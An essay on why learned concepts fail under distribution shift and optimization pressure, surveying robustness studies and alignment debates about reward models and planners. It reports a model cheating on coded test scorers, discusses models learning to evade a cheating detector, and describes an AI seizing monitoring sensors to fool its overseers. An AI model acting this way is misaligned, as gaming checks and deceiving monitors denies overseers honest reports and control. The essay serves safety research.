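Many systems are now trained or evaluated with scores that don't come from a neural network. For example, a programmer may write a set of tests and give credit to any code that passes them. If a system passes the tests without solving the problem, the scorer has still computed exactly what the programmer wrote. The fault is in the specification, as with the Outcome Pump, rather than in a learned concept that diverged from the intended one. A reward model that scores a bad summary highly is a different case, because people trained it to reproduce their judgment and it failed to.

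Under optimization, both learned reward models and written rules can become poor guides to quality. Stiennon and colleagues also selected summaries by ROUGE, a standard formula that measures how much wording a summary shares with a human-written one. In best-of-n selection with up to 2,048 candidates, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level under ROUGE than under the reward models. A learned judgment can therefore remain useful under more optimization than a simple written rule, even though only the learned judgment can suffer from concept divergence.

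Recent reports of cheating by leading models often involve scorers written in code. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had evaluated with the same setup (METR, 2026). It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
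|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Removed from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The estimate changes more than twentyfold depending on how METR counts the same attempts, and METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The result is good evidence that a capable model will exploit a coded scorer, but not about what happens when one optimizes against a learned judgment. We also can't tell from the figures whether the model had learned a wrong idea of what its users wanted or knew what they wanted and pursued the score anyway.

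Training can involve both kinds of scorer when developers use a learned detector to catch cheating. If they also train the model to avoid what the detector flags, training rewards cheating that the detector misses as much as it rewards honest work. METR raised a similar concern about successors to GPT-5.6 Sol. It found Sol's fairly overt misbehavior partly reassuring, as a sign that OpenAI's monitoring could catch more serious problems, but wrote that much less visible misbehavior in a future model could be more worrying, because the model might have learned to evade detection. METR also approved of OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning. Such training would have put pressure on the model to conceal its intentions.

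## Whether protection against one failure protects against the other

Distribution shift and optimization pressure both cause harm by introducing inputs from D, the set on which the learned and intended concepts disagree. Emptying D would prevent both failures, but real remedies remove only part of it. If the failures are distinct in practice, some networks should have gained protection against one but not the other. Image classifiers offer the best test of this, because researchers have tested hundreds of them for both failures.

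### New photographs

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori, Dave and colleagues tested 204 networks under 213 conditions. Each network sorts photos into the classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photos. The networks included 78 ordinary ones, 86 that developers had tried to make more robust, some by adversarial training, and 30 trained on much more data. Some conditions altered existing photos with blur, simulated fog or an adversarial search. Others used new, unaltered photos, such as those in ImageNetV2, a second test set that researchers collected by repeating the original procedure.

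A network may do well on new photos only because it is more accurate in general. Suppose one network falls from 80 percent on the old photos to 75 on the new ones, and another falls from 90 to 76. The second scores higher on the new photos, but it lost 14 points while the first lost 5. To correct for this, Taori and colleagues used the ordinary networks to fit a curve that predicts accuracy on the new photos from accuracy on the old. A network's effective robustness is the number of points by which its accuracy on the new photos exceeds this prediction. They also compared each treated network with the untreated one it came from, since a treatment can raise effective robustness while lowering accuracy on both sets of photos.

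Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had almost no correlation with resistance to adversarial search (−0.05) and a weak correlation with resistance to blur, fog and similar corruptions (0.24). These correlations are low partly because effective robustness varied little. The curve fit the ordinary networks almost perfectly, and even the best of the highly accurate networks beat it by only about 2 points. Still, adversarial training greatly improves accuracy under attack but brought no comparable gain on the new photos.

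Adversarial training did help in a test that used video. For each network, Taori and colleagues took the frame it handled worst among about 20 neighboring frames that look alike to people. Adversarially trained networks beat the prediction by an average of 6.7 points on one video collection and 4.9 on another, although adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50, a common design, still got fewer of these frames right than the ordinary version. Taori and colleagues count this as a natural shift, but under the dependence test it is optimization pressure, because a different network would have had different worst frames. Protection against the search used in adversarial training therefore carried over to a milder search.

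The results on ImageNet-R are a real exception. This set contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects, and nobody chose them separately for each network. One adversarially trained network beat the prediction by 22.7 points and beat its counterpart without adversarial training by 5.7 points.

Inputs chosen because one network gets them wrong can also act as an ordinary distribution shift for other networks. ImageNet-A is a set of photos selected for being misclassified by a ResNet-50. Networks less accurate than ResNet-50 did little better than chance on these photos. Above that level, each extra point of ordinary ImageNet accuracy brought at least 8 points on ImageNet-A, because later networks made different mistakes from ResNet-50's.

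### Backgrounds

Adversarial training can even make a network more vulnerable to natural distribution shift. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) explain why in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, using a model that adds up weighted features. Some features, such as the object in a photo, determine the label, while others, such as the background, are only correlated with it in the training data.

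Suppose the background feature always agrees with the object feature in training. A network that puts all its weight on the object feature then labels the training photos as well as one that splits its weight evenly between the two. An attacker who can change the features by up to ε can move the network's score by the following multiples of ε. In the last column, the background feature varies three times as much as the object feature, so it needs only a third of the weight to contribute the same amount.

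| What ε limits | All weight on the object | Weight split evenly | Split, with a larger background feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sum of all changes | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The straight-line distance | 1 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| The largest single change | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |

A network with a lower number is harder to attack. Adversarial training therefore favors relying on the background under the first two limits, and under the third if the background feature is larger.

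Moayeri and colleagues then tested twenty adversarially trained ImageNet networks, ten for each of the last two limits. One test used Waterbirds, a set of composite images in which 95 percent of the training examples show land birds on land and water birds on water. When the background didn't match the bird, all ten networks trained against the distance limit and six of the ten trained against the other limit lost more accuracy than ordinary networks. In a similar test that pasted objects onto random backgrounds, the corresponding counts were nine and five.

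The harm appeared only when the shift broke the link between object and background. On blurred and noisy photos, which keep their backgrounds, the adversarially trained networks lost about the same share of their accuracy as ordinary ones. The adversarially trained networks lost a larger share than ordinary ones on ObjectNet, a set of photos that people took at home of household objects in unusual positions and settings.

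The tank story shows how this could happen. Changes small enough to preserve a photo's label can't turn a cloudy day into a sunny one, so adversarial training would never show the network a cloudy forest without tanks. It might even strengthen the network's reliance on the weather, because altering a whole sky takes a large total change.

Learning the wrong concept can also make a network harder to fool. Moayeri and colleagues gave small photos a faint red or green tint that usually matched their class. The more reliable the tint, the more accurate the networks were under attack, as long as tint and class were linked the same way in the test photos.

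Training on data altered by an attacker doesn't always make a classifier less robust to distribution shift. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) analyzed simple classifiers trained this way in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*. When the attacker could change every feature by up to a fixed amount and the misleading feature was only moderately reliable in training, the altered data made the classifier more robust to a shift. This also happened when the misleading feature was highly reliable, if the correct one was easier to learn. They checked these results on artificial data, so it is unknown how often real photos meet the conditions.

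### Random noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, make the best case that the two failures have a common cause. Random noise is a distribution shift without optimization pressure, because it doesn't depend on the network. They argue that a network's error rate under noise predicts how close to the original input a search will find an error.

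Suppose the boundary between right and wrong answers near a photo is flat, and noise changes each pixel value by a random amount with standard deviation σ. If the network gets 1 percent of the noisy copies wrong, the boundary must be 2.33σ from the photo, because a normally distributed quantity is more than 2.33 standard deviations above its average 1 percent of the time. With σ = 0.1, the nearest error is 0.23 from the photo. But a noisy copy of an image with 3,072 pixel values is typically 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5, from the original, which is about 24 times as far as the nearest error.

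Real networks came fairly close to this prediction. For one ImageNet photo, the network mislabeled 0.1 percent of noisy copies as "miniature poodle". The formula predicted that the nearest such error would be at a distance of 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189. Adversarial training also reduced errors under noise, and training on noisy images gave some protection against attacks. Several published defenses that later attacks had defeated also failed to reduce errors under noise.

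For the noisy copies themselves, Ford and colleagues used a theorem that holds for any network. If a network gets 1 percent of the copies wrong, at least half of all the copies lie within 2.33σ of an error. Protecting noisy images against a search therefore requires lowering the ordinary error rate under noise, much as protecting the points on the spheres required lowering the error rate there.

This is strong evidence that the same region of errors can cause both failures, although noise may land there one time in a hundred and a search nearly every time. The link also weakens for other kinds of shift. On images with severely altered contrast, an adversarially trained network was 55.3 percent accurate and an ordinary one 85.7 percent, and fog had a similar effect. Ford and colleagues also found a digit network that adversarial training had protected against small changes but not against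 noise.

### Newer networks and vision-language models

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) measured nine qualities in 326 networks. Adversarially trained networks did better than matched ordinary ones on test sets that included sketches, silhouettes and images with altered textures. They also relied more on shape and less on texture, which probably explains both this gain and the result on paintings and sculptures. A small change can reverse a faint texture more easily than it can reverse an outline.

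Hesse and colleagues divide accuracy on the shifted images by ordinary accuracy, which adversarial training lowers. A network that falls from 80 to 20 percent scores 0.25, and one that falls from 60 to 18 percent scores 0.30 although it gets fewer shifted images right. Some of the measured gain could therefore come from dividing by a lower ordinary accuracy.

Other results point to separate mechanisms. In Hesse and colleagues' comparison, training on a larger dataset improved nearly every quality but made transformers, a common type of network, less resistant to attack. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) compared 55 networks and found a tradeoff within each design between robustness to attack and robustness to distribution shift. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) followed 231 networks as they learned new tasks. Their resistance to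 attack rose at first and then declined, while their accuracy on shifted images changed along with their ordinary accuracy.

The contrast is sharpest in CLIP, the OpenAI model that matches images with text. Its training data come from the web and are far more varied than ImageNet, which gave it a good deal of protection against new inputs but almost none against a search. *R-TPT* (2025) reports that CLIP copes with distribution shifts but gets only 0.1 percent of ImageNet photos right under attack. In *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025), CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 59.72 percent to zero when a search could change each pixel value by up to 4/255.

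Six adversarially trained versions of CLIP in the same comparison got between 0.16 and 3.71 percent right under attack. Their accuracy on unaltered photos fell to between 28 and 49 percent. Their developers had trained them on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller collection, so the protection had to carry over to unfamiliar photos, which may be why so little of it remained.

In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) tested 22 vision-language models and found that adversarially trained CLIP did worse than ordinary CLIP on ImageNet-A and on photos of objects with misleading labels, such as a cat labeled "dog". They call these images adversarial, but nobody had searched for errors made by the particular networks being compared, so for those networks the images are closer to an ordinary distribution shift. The tests mostly used fixed image-processing components with other parts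 added, and complete systems may behave differently.

### When protection carries over

In these studies, a remedy for one failure also protected against the other when the inputs it covered resembled those involved in the other failure. Adversarial training covers small changes in every direction around a photo, so it helps with random noise. It also helps with sketches because it discourages reliance on faint textures. It doesn't cover new backgrounds, and it often makes models perform worse on them.

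Training against an adversarial search also protected Abdel Sadek and colleagues' maze agents against ordinary distribution shift. The search could edit the mazes themselves, so it produced the same kinds of mazes that appeared in the test. A search limited to slight pixel changes would probably not have produced mazes with the cheese in a different place.

Good evidence therefore supports treating the two failures as separate for image classifiers facing new photographs or backgrounds, and it is strongest for CLIP. Treating them as separate is a poor approximation when image classifiers face random noise. There is much less evidence for reward models and game-playing agents, because none of the large comparative studies tested them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found weak evidence that a reward model's ordinary error on held-back comparisons predicts performance under selection, which hints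 that the two failures are connected in reward models.

### Two remedies and a capable searcher

More varied training data reduces the number of unfamiliar inputs, but a search can still fail by finding a single remaining error. In the earlier best-of-100,000 example, retraining halved the ordinary error rate but barely changed the error rate after selection.

The variety must also be the right kind. Taori and colleagues trained networks on random subsets of ImageNet as small as one thirty-second of the full set. Larger subsets raised accuracy but not effective robustness. One network trained on 300 times as much data as usual had no effective robustness either. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared four versions of CLIP with the same design and different training data, and likewise found that selecting the data carefully mattered more than having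 more of it. Even a remedy aimed at one shift can fail when that shift changes slightly. Ford and colleagues trained a network on noisy images, and it was 57 percent accurate on severe noise. Its accuracy was only 10 percent when the noisy images had been saved as compressed files, which look almost the same to people.

Adversarial training addresses the search directly, but engineers must specify the set S of inputs the search may reach and know the correct label for each. With photos, they can limit S to slight changes that don't alter the label. The training gives no guarantee outside S, where Salvatore and colleagues found confident errors even in the most robust networks.

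For a capable AI acting in the world, S would have to cover A, the growing set of things the AI can make. Engineers can't list everything in A if some of it depends on technology that nobody has invented. They could define S very broadly, for example as any physical arrangement of matter, but then their search during training would have to be about as good as the AI's later search. A weaker search will miss errors that the AI can find, as happened with KataGo when new adversaries beat the defended versions.

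Labeling new examples is a separate difficulty, because people would have to judge any that aren't slight variations of ones already labeled. A molecular smiley face would be easy to judge, but it would be harder to judge a complicated plan whose effects people can't foresee, or a case like Terri Schiavo's. A search for high scores may also favor cases that look good to the judges but aren't. Adding these to the training set with the wrong labels would teach the network the judges' mistakes.

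Both conditions can hold for a weaker system. When a program picks the best of 100 short summaries, the engineers know where the candidates come from and people can read the winners. As the system's reach grows, the engineers might turn to another capable AI to find errors and propose labels. Yudkowsky raised a difficulty with this kind of plan in the 2018 exchange quoted in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*. He argued that people can assume gradient descent is neutral, but that any optimizer able to reproduce humanlike thinking within the boundary that human labels imply would be too powerful for that assumption. The same doubt applies to an AI that searches for errors, because it might leave out those that serve its own goals.

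## Whether a capable AI must search for its own concept's errors

The optimization reading of the smiling-faces argument assumes that some process searches for whatever the learned concept rates highest. Best-of-n selection and gradient searches on image classifiers do this by design. A capable AI might pursue its goals without such a search. Errors that only a search can find would then matter much less, and a good record on ordinary cases would be a better guide to the AI's safety.

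### Faces with noses

Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile* that leaving one component, such as boredom, out of a machine's values could ruin the future. Katja Grace (2022) replied in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that human faces are "fragile" in the same sense, because a face without a nose no longer looks human, yet programs that learn faces from photographs still generate faces with noses. She showed eight portraits from a website that generates pictures of nonexistent people, and said she hadn't picked the best ones. She had once seen a face made of neon green goo on the site, but almost none of its faces were misshapen.

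She wrote that a person writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom, much as a child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose. She guessed that the plan in 2009 was closer to writing values down. A system that learns from plenty of data is more likely to get many things slightly wrong, so what matters is how much harm slight errors do.

Grace thought small errors in an AI's learned values might do little harm. People's values already differ, and one person might reach different conclusions depending on how she reflected. A future shaped by an AI with slightly different values could therefore be no worse than one shaped by other people. She found it plausible that if AI learned her values as well as it has learned faces, it would carry them out better than she does. She made an exception for a system that understands its situation and only pretends to have the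 goals its trainers want, since its real goals could be almost anything.

The portraits are good evidence against the idea that a learner will usually miss a whole component of a complicated concept. They are weaker evidence about molecular smiley faces, because the smile detector in Yudkowsky's scenario could have sorted every ordinary portrait correctly and still been wrong about an object that no portrait shows.

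### The most face-like image

When Ronny Fernandez asked on Twitter for responses to the essay, Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, wrote that someone should wake him "when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". He later explained that he accepted AIs can figure out what a face is, but thought the most face-like thing they could come up with wouldn't look very human.

Commenters disagreed about what "most face-like" means for a program like the one behind the website. Engineers build such a program by training two networks together. The generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture, and the discriminator learns to tell those pictures from real photographs. The generator learns to make pictures that the discriminator classifies as real. One commenter took "most face-like" to mean the generator's most probable picture, which comes from setting all the random numbers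 to zero, their most likely value. Doing this with a generator of this type produced an ordinary face.

Another commenter replied that an agent with a goal doesn't want the most probable result. Someone trying to write a superb essay wants the one that scores highest on quality, not the most probable one, which according to a language model might be a single word. Likewise, the relevant picture is the one that a face classifier or the discriminator scores highest. Others objected that nobody uses image generators that way. A defender of Soares's test answered that people avoid doing so because they know the pictures would be unrealistic, which is what the example was meant to show.

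The classifier experiments described earlier mostly favor Soares, since searches for highly rated images usually ended in static or odd patterns.

Human concepts might also fail his test. One commenter expected that a picture optimized to excite the face-detecting circuits in a particular person's brain would look horrible too. If that is right, people can use concepts that fail under maximization because they don't search for the most face-like face, and failing the test would be dangerous only for a machine that does search for such extremes.

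Grace's comparison has a different weakness. Training a face generator already puts optimization pressure on a learned concept, since the generator keeps adjusting its pictures to fool the discriminator. The generated faces still have noses because the discriminator also keeps learning from a large supply of real photographs. One commenter predicted that if engineers stopped training the discriminator but kept training the generator, the pictures would become weird and inhuman. The commenter hadn't tested this, but the prediction fits what happened in Pong when researchers froze the reward predictor.

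Continuous relearning therefore works for faces, a task where correct examples are easy to get. Fernandez pointed out that values differ from faces in this respect. People recognize human faces perfectly or almost perfectly, but they can mistake an awful state of the world for a wonderful one. A machine that learned from their judgments could make the same mistake.

### Generation with a guide

Many image generators use diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it in small steps until a picture typical of the training data remains. Guided generation also uses a classifier to steer each step toward pictures that it would label, say, "face". The procedure therefore samples from a distribution and selects for a high classifier score at the same time.

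In the ideal case, guidance multiplies the probability of each picture by the classifier's confidence raised to the power s, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. This is the formula given earlier for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, with the logarithm of the confidence as the score and s in place of 1/β.

Suppose the classifier is 90 percent confident about realistic faces but 99.99 percent confident about a certain kind of static, and the unguided generator makes the faces a billion times as often. With s = 10, the faces are still about 350 million times as common as the static, but with s = 200, the static is more common. The classifier's error is the same at both settings, but moderate guidance rarely exposes it because the generator almost never makes static.

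One commenter thought that an AI could plan by having a generative model propose realistic courses of events and a learned judge steer it toward good ones. Such a planner wouldn't produce the equivalent of a grotesque maximal face, however hard it optimized. Its typical failure would be like producing a realistic picture of a corpse when someone had asked for a happy person, because the judge was too weak to tell good plans from bad ones. The commenter proposed to keep retraining the judge as the generator improved.

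The critic replied that guidance stays realistic by trading quality for typicality. That works for faces, which are common in photographs. The critic predicted that a diffusion model trained on every kind of picture except faces would be very hard, or impossible, to guide to a good face. Nobody in the exchange tested this. If the prediction also holds for plans, a planner that stays close to familiar courses of events will miss most of the very good ones, because a much better future would probably look strange today.

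Grace's comparison with faces therefore holds when an AI's task is to produce more of something that is already plentiful, and Soares's holds when an AI picks whatever scores highest.

### Errors that are small only in familiar cases

Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, acknowledged that errors do little harm if they are small in every possible state. If the score is always within ε of the true value, the highest-scoring state is at most 2ε worse than the best one. But they expected the score to be nearly perfect in simple cases that people easily understand and completely wrong in some others.

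Their main example is an AI that takes control of all the sensors people use to monitor it, so that everything looks fine when it isn't. A reward model trained on people's judgments could be right in most normal situations and still give this one a high score. Grace had written that she couldn't describe a slight difference in values that would be catastrophic. She considered an AI with a slightly different idea of justice and one that valued satisfaction a little more relative to joy. The sensor case is a better candidate, because the error is slight when averaged over familiar situations. It also differs from an ordinary disagreement between people because, as Jenner and Treutlein note, presumably everyone would object to the hacked sensors if they knew what was happening.

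More examples of the same kind wouldn't correct this error, because the people labeling them would be fooled too. Jenner and Treutlein therefore don't consider the limited number of training examples the main problem. They think even a perfect prediction of how people would answer every possible comparison wouldn't be safe to optimize.

They also doubted that the success with faces would extend to tasks beyond human ability. A face generator can imitate existing photographs, but there are no examples of superhuman performance to imitate. The obvious alternative is to optimize against a discriminator, but current discriminators don't withstand that optimization.

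The sensor example still depends on the disputed assumption that the AI looks for the outcome with the highest score. Such an AI would have a strong reason to seize the sensors, while one that sampled from the ways people ordinarily run a factory would hardly ever do so.

### An agent that doesn't pursue a grade

In a 2022 essay, the alignment researcher Alex Turner and his coauthor Garrett Baker argued that engineers shouldn't design agents with a motive to exploit adversarial inputs. In a common design they described, an actor proposes plans and a grader scores them, for instance by predicting how many diamonds each plan would produce. If the actor cares only about the grade, it will look for plans that fool the grader, since these can score higher than any plan that really makes diamonds. The same problem arises when the grader is a formula inside the agent's own planning rather than a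 device the actor could tamper with.

Simple goals don't help much. In Turner and Baker's view, a superintelligent actor searching over real-world plans would also fool a grader that only checked whether the actor had planted flowers or moved a single strawberry. They inferred that the difficulty comes from the design, whatever the goal. Yudkowsky, by contrast, emphasized how complicated human values are. The attacks on KataGo lend Turner and Baker's view some support, because winning at Go is a simple and exactly defined goal.

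The essay illustrates the alternative with a mother who wants her son to work hard and behave well. In the example, she can choose what he cares about. He could be a "value-child", who cares about working hard and behaving well, or an "evaluation-child", who cares about doing whatever she would judge to be working hard and behaving well.

At first, the mother would see no difference between the two children. As evaluation-child gets smarter, he finds flaws in his model of her judgment. She has a crush on the gym teacher, so the model rates plans that keep him near the gym slightly too highly. Eventually he discovers that if he writes certain scribbles on a blackboard and tilts his head 63 degrees to the left, the model returns ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. Value-child has no reason to look for the scribbles, because writing them wouldn't be working hard.

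Value-child can still make mistakes through regressional Goodhart, and comparing more plans makes them larger. Suppose all the plans are equally good and his estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. He will overestimate the best-looking of three plans by 0.85 on average, and the best-looking of a million by about 4.9. Turner said that he himself usually considers at most three plans, and he expected the resulting errors to be fairly small.

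In a second essay, Turner told a detailed story, which he called speculative, about how value-child might think. The boy arrives at school and finds his friends talking about a video game. He predicts that if he stays, he will daydream in math class, which bothers him because he wants to work hard. He asks one of them about a homework problem and starts walking away. His values lead him to look for a remedy for what he expects to happen, but he never searches all possible mornings for the one he would rate highest.

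Value-child still passes the dependence test for optimization pressure, because he would make different choices if he had learned a different concept of hard work. Turner argues that this pressure is much weaker than in a search over all plans and isn't directed at the concept's errors.

The CoinRun agent ran through the end wall even though its own estimates of future reward were highest just before the wall. It had a learned evaluation but didn't act to keep that evaluation high, which is a small piece of evidence that an AI need not search for its own concept's errors. The agent was very simple and didn't plan ahead, so the result shows that training can produce such an agent but not that a capable planner would behave the same way.

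### Whether useful planning comes to the same thing

One commenter on the first essay thought Turner was simply advising people not to build AI systems that search for high-scoring plans. That might be enough if planning turned out not to be useful, or if people could be persuaded to avoid it. Otherwise, someone would still have to find a way to get the benefits of planning without the danger. Another commenter thought human brains choose plans more or less by optimizing the output of a grader, and doubted anyone could build a general AI that worked differently.

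Turner disagreed about brains, arguing that people don't search every possible plan for the one their values rate highest. He expected such a search to return a terrible plan, perhaps one that left the person twitching on the floor, and people don't choose plans like that.

Wei Dai, another participant, argued that an AI that didn't at least approximate maximization would lose to one that did in a fair contest, such as economic competition from equal starting positions. Turner thought the maximizer would lose, because it has to spend effort defending its evaluation against plans its own search turns up. A sensible planner saves that effort by never searching where it would find such plans, just as a person can choose not to seek out arguments designed to manipulate her.

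Dai replied that such a planner still maximizes over whatever plans it hasn't ruled out. People plan the way Turner describes, and they still fall for scams and invent destructive ideologies, sometimes while sincerely trying to answer hard questions. An AI as capable as a society might have to search as much as a society does, and could come across as many dangerous ideas. Turner accepted that people sometimes fall for such ideas and raised his estimate of how common the ideas are. He still considered this a smaller problem than a design that seeks them out.

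The difficulty of the task also matters. Grace described systems that make some outcome more likely without searching for new ways to achieve it. For example, a program built from a huge number of reflexes might tidy a house reliably without tending to become a maximizer. She added that if maximizers cause trouble whenever users specify a goal imperfectly, customers have a reason to prefer a milder system.

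Jenner and Treutlein accepted this for tasks like driving a car from one place to another. But a system that reliably does something nobody has yet managed to do must, almost by definition, find a new method. They also expected competition to make tasks harder. For example, an AI that places advertisements may be enough to win an election, but not once the other party has one too.

A new way to achieve a goal needn't exploit an error in the system's concept of that goal. For example, a program can discover a new drug, and people can check whether it works. The argument from difficulty shows that capable systems will face situations unlike those they learned from, which is the shift in the smiling-faces scenario, but not that they will prefer plans their learned concept overrates.

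In a related online discussion, two commenters considered an agent that uses one network to suggest actions, another to predict their results and a third to estimate how good those results are. The agent looks ahead through many sequences of actions and takes the action with the highest estimate. Even the commenter who took Turner's side agreed that this agent optimizes its own value estimates. Strong Go programs work roughly this way, so agents of the kind Turner warned about already exist, at least for board games.

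### Who decides what counts as a mistake

Suppose a programmer wants an AI that makes diamonds. In Turner's design, the AI values diamonds directly, which has to mean diamonds as the AI understands them. A commenter on the second essay pointed out that if the AI's concept differs from the programmer's, the AI may make something she wouldn't call a diamond. She would say it had exploited a loophole, but by its own standard it would have found a clever way to make lots of diamonds. This conflict is between the machine and the programmer, so it is easier to overlook than in an AI with a separate grader, where the conflict is visible inside the machine.

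The same commenter thought that Turner's objections applied mainly to simple graders that nobody updates and that evaluate an enormous range of plans. After they talked, Turner blamed his own unclear writing for the apparent disagreement. He added a note to the first essay explaining that he objected only to agents whose main or only goal is the grader's output.

Another reader, tailcalled, gives an example in which value-child reads some popular neuroscience, concludes that surgery could make him more hardworking, and asks a friend to operate on him. He dies because he overestimated his friend's skill. This is a disaster by his own standards, and he would have rejected the plan if he had known more, so his values give him a reason to check such plans carefully.

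A machine that counts molecular smiley faces as smiles has no such reason. However long it reflected, it would consider a galaxy full of them a success, unless it also cared about what its makers meant. Under Turner's argument, an agent therefore has a motive to avoid errors it would recognize as errors, but not differences between its values and ours. He acknowledged this, writing that a value-child with bad values "will kill you".

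Such a machine would still have to think of the smiley faces. In the related discussion, the commenters imagined an AI trained to make diamonds whose concept of diamonds also covers "liemonds", fake diamonds that are much easier to produce in bulk. The commenter on Turner's side saw no reason for the AI to think of liemonds. It had earned its rewards with diamonds, so it would study geology or visit jewelers, mostly learn how to get real diamonds, and improve as it found more. It would look for liemonds only if it set out to maximize its own value estimates.

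The opponent answered that an intelligent planner finds such things without setting out to exploit anything. A person who values saving lives might decide to freeze people's heads so that a computer can later run their minds in a pleasant simulation. She acquired that value by caring about living people with bodies and genes. An engineer in evolution's place would regard the plan as a bizarre loophole, since the simulated people have no genes. But she is thinking hard about how to save more lives, not trying to fool herself, and her concept of a life extends to the new case.

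The example is persuasive because people do have ideas like this, but only some people have them, and fewer act on them. How often an AI would act on such an idea depends on which plans occur to it. Suppose it considers three plans for each decision, and one in a million of the plans that occur to it involves liemonds. By the limit for best-of-n selection, the chance that it chooses liemonds in a given decision is at most three in a million. That is far safer than a search through all plans, which would find them every time.

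The one-in-a-million figure will change, however. As the AI learns more chemistry, new plans will occur to it whatever its concept of a diamond is. If it makes liemonds once and counts them as a great success, similar plans may occur to it more often. The habits that keep it focused on real diamonds could then start to favor liemonds. Neither side had evidence about how fast this would happen in a capable system, or whether people would notice in time to correct it.

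### Choosing at random from the top fraction

Engineers could also keep the search but limit its strength. A quantilizer starts with a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those people would take in the same situation. It ranks the actions by their learned score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random, favoring common actions over rare ones. It imitates people when q = 1 and becomes a maximizer as q approaches zero.

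This procedure makes any action at most 1/q times as likely as it was before. A quantilizer that keeps the top 1 percent can therefore cause at most 100 times the expected harm of an ordinary action, whatever the kind of harm. This limit holds even if the engineers don't know which actions the learned score overrates, but they need ordinary actions to be very safe because the limit is a multiple of the harm those actions already cause.

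Suppose there are a million equally likely actions. One is disastrous but gets the highest score. The score is accurate for all the others, whose true values are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Actions kept | Chance of picking the disastrous one | Average true value of the others kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.75 |
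| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 2.67 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3.37 |
| 2 | 1 in 2 | 4.86 |
| 1 | Certain | None kept |

Keeping 10,000 actions gives up nearly half the value of the best harmless action, but the risk of disaster is only 1 in 10,000 per choice. Over a thousand choices, the chance of at least one disaster is nearly 10 percent. Best-of-100 selection has the same hundredfold limit and gives similar results, averaging about 2.5.

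A quantilizer's disadvantage is greatest when only a very unusual action will do, because the limit of 1/q applies to brilliant actions as well as disastrous ones. If only one action in the million would solve an important problem, a quantilizer that keeps 10,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing it. To get an even chance of the best harmless action in the example, the engineers would have to keep only two actions, and the other one is the disaster. Quantilizers therefore suit tasks that people already do fairly well, but Jenner and Treutlein were worried about tasks that nobody can do yet.

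Errors in the learned score also affect a quantilizer. If the score overrates 2 percent of ordinary actions and ranks them above all the rest, a quantilizer that chooses from the top 1 percent will choose only overrated actions. An error rate that large would probably show up in tests on ordinary actions, so those tests are more useful for a quantilizer than for a maximizer.

Turner doubted that engineers could choose the starting distribution and the fraction well enough. If every possible plan starts with equal probability, there may be no fraction for which most of the plans kept would produce real diamonds. Starting with human actions avoids many bizarre plans, but a commenter in the debate about faces pointed out that a person could still do at least one dangerous thing, which is to try to build an AI that maximizes a score. A learned judge might well rate that action highly.
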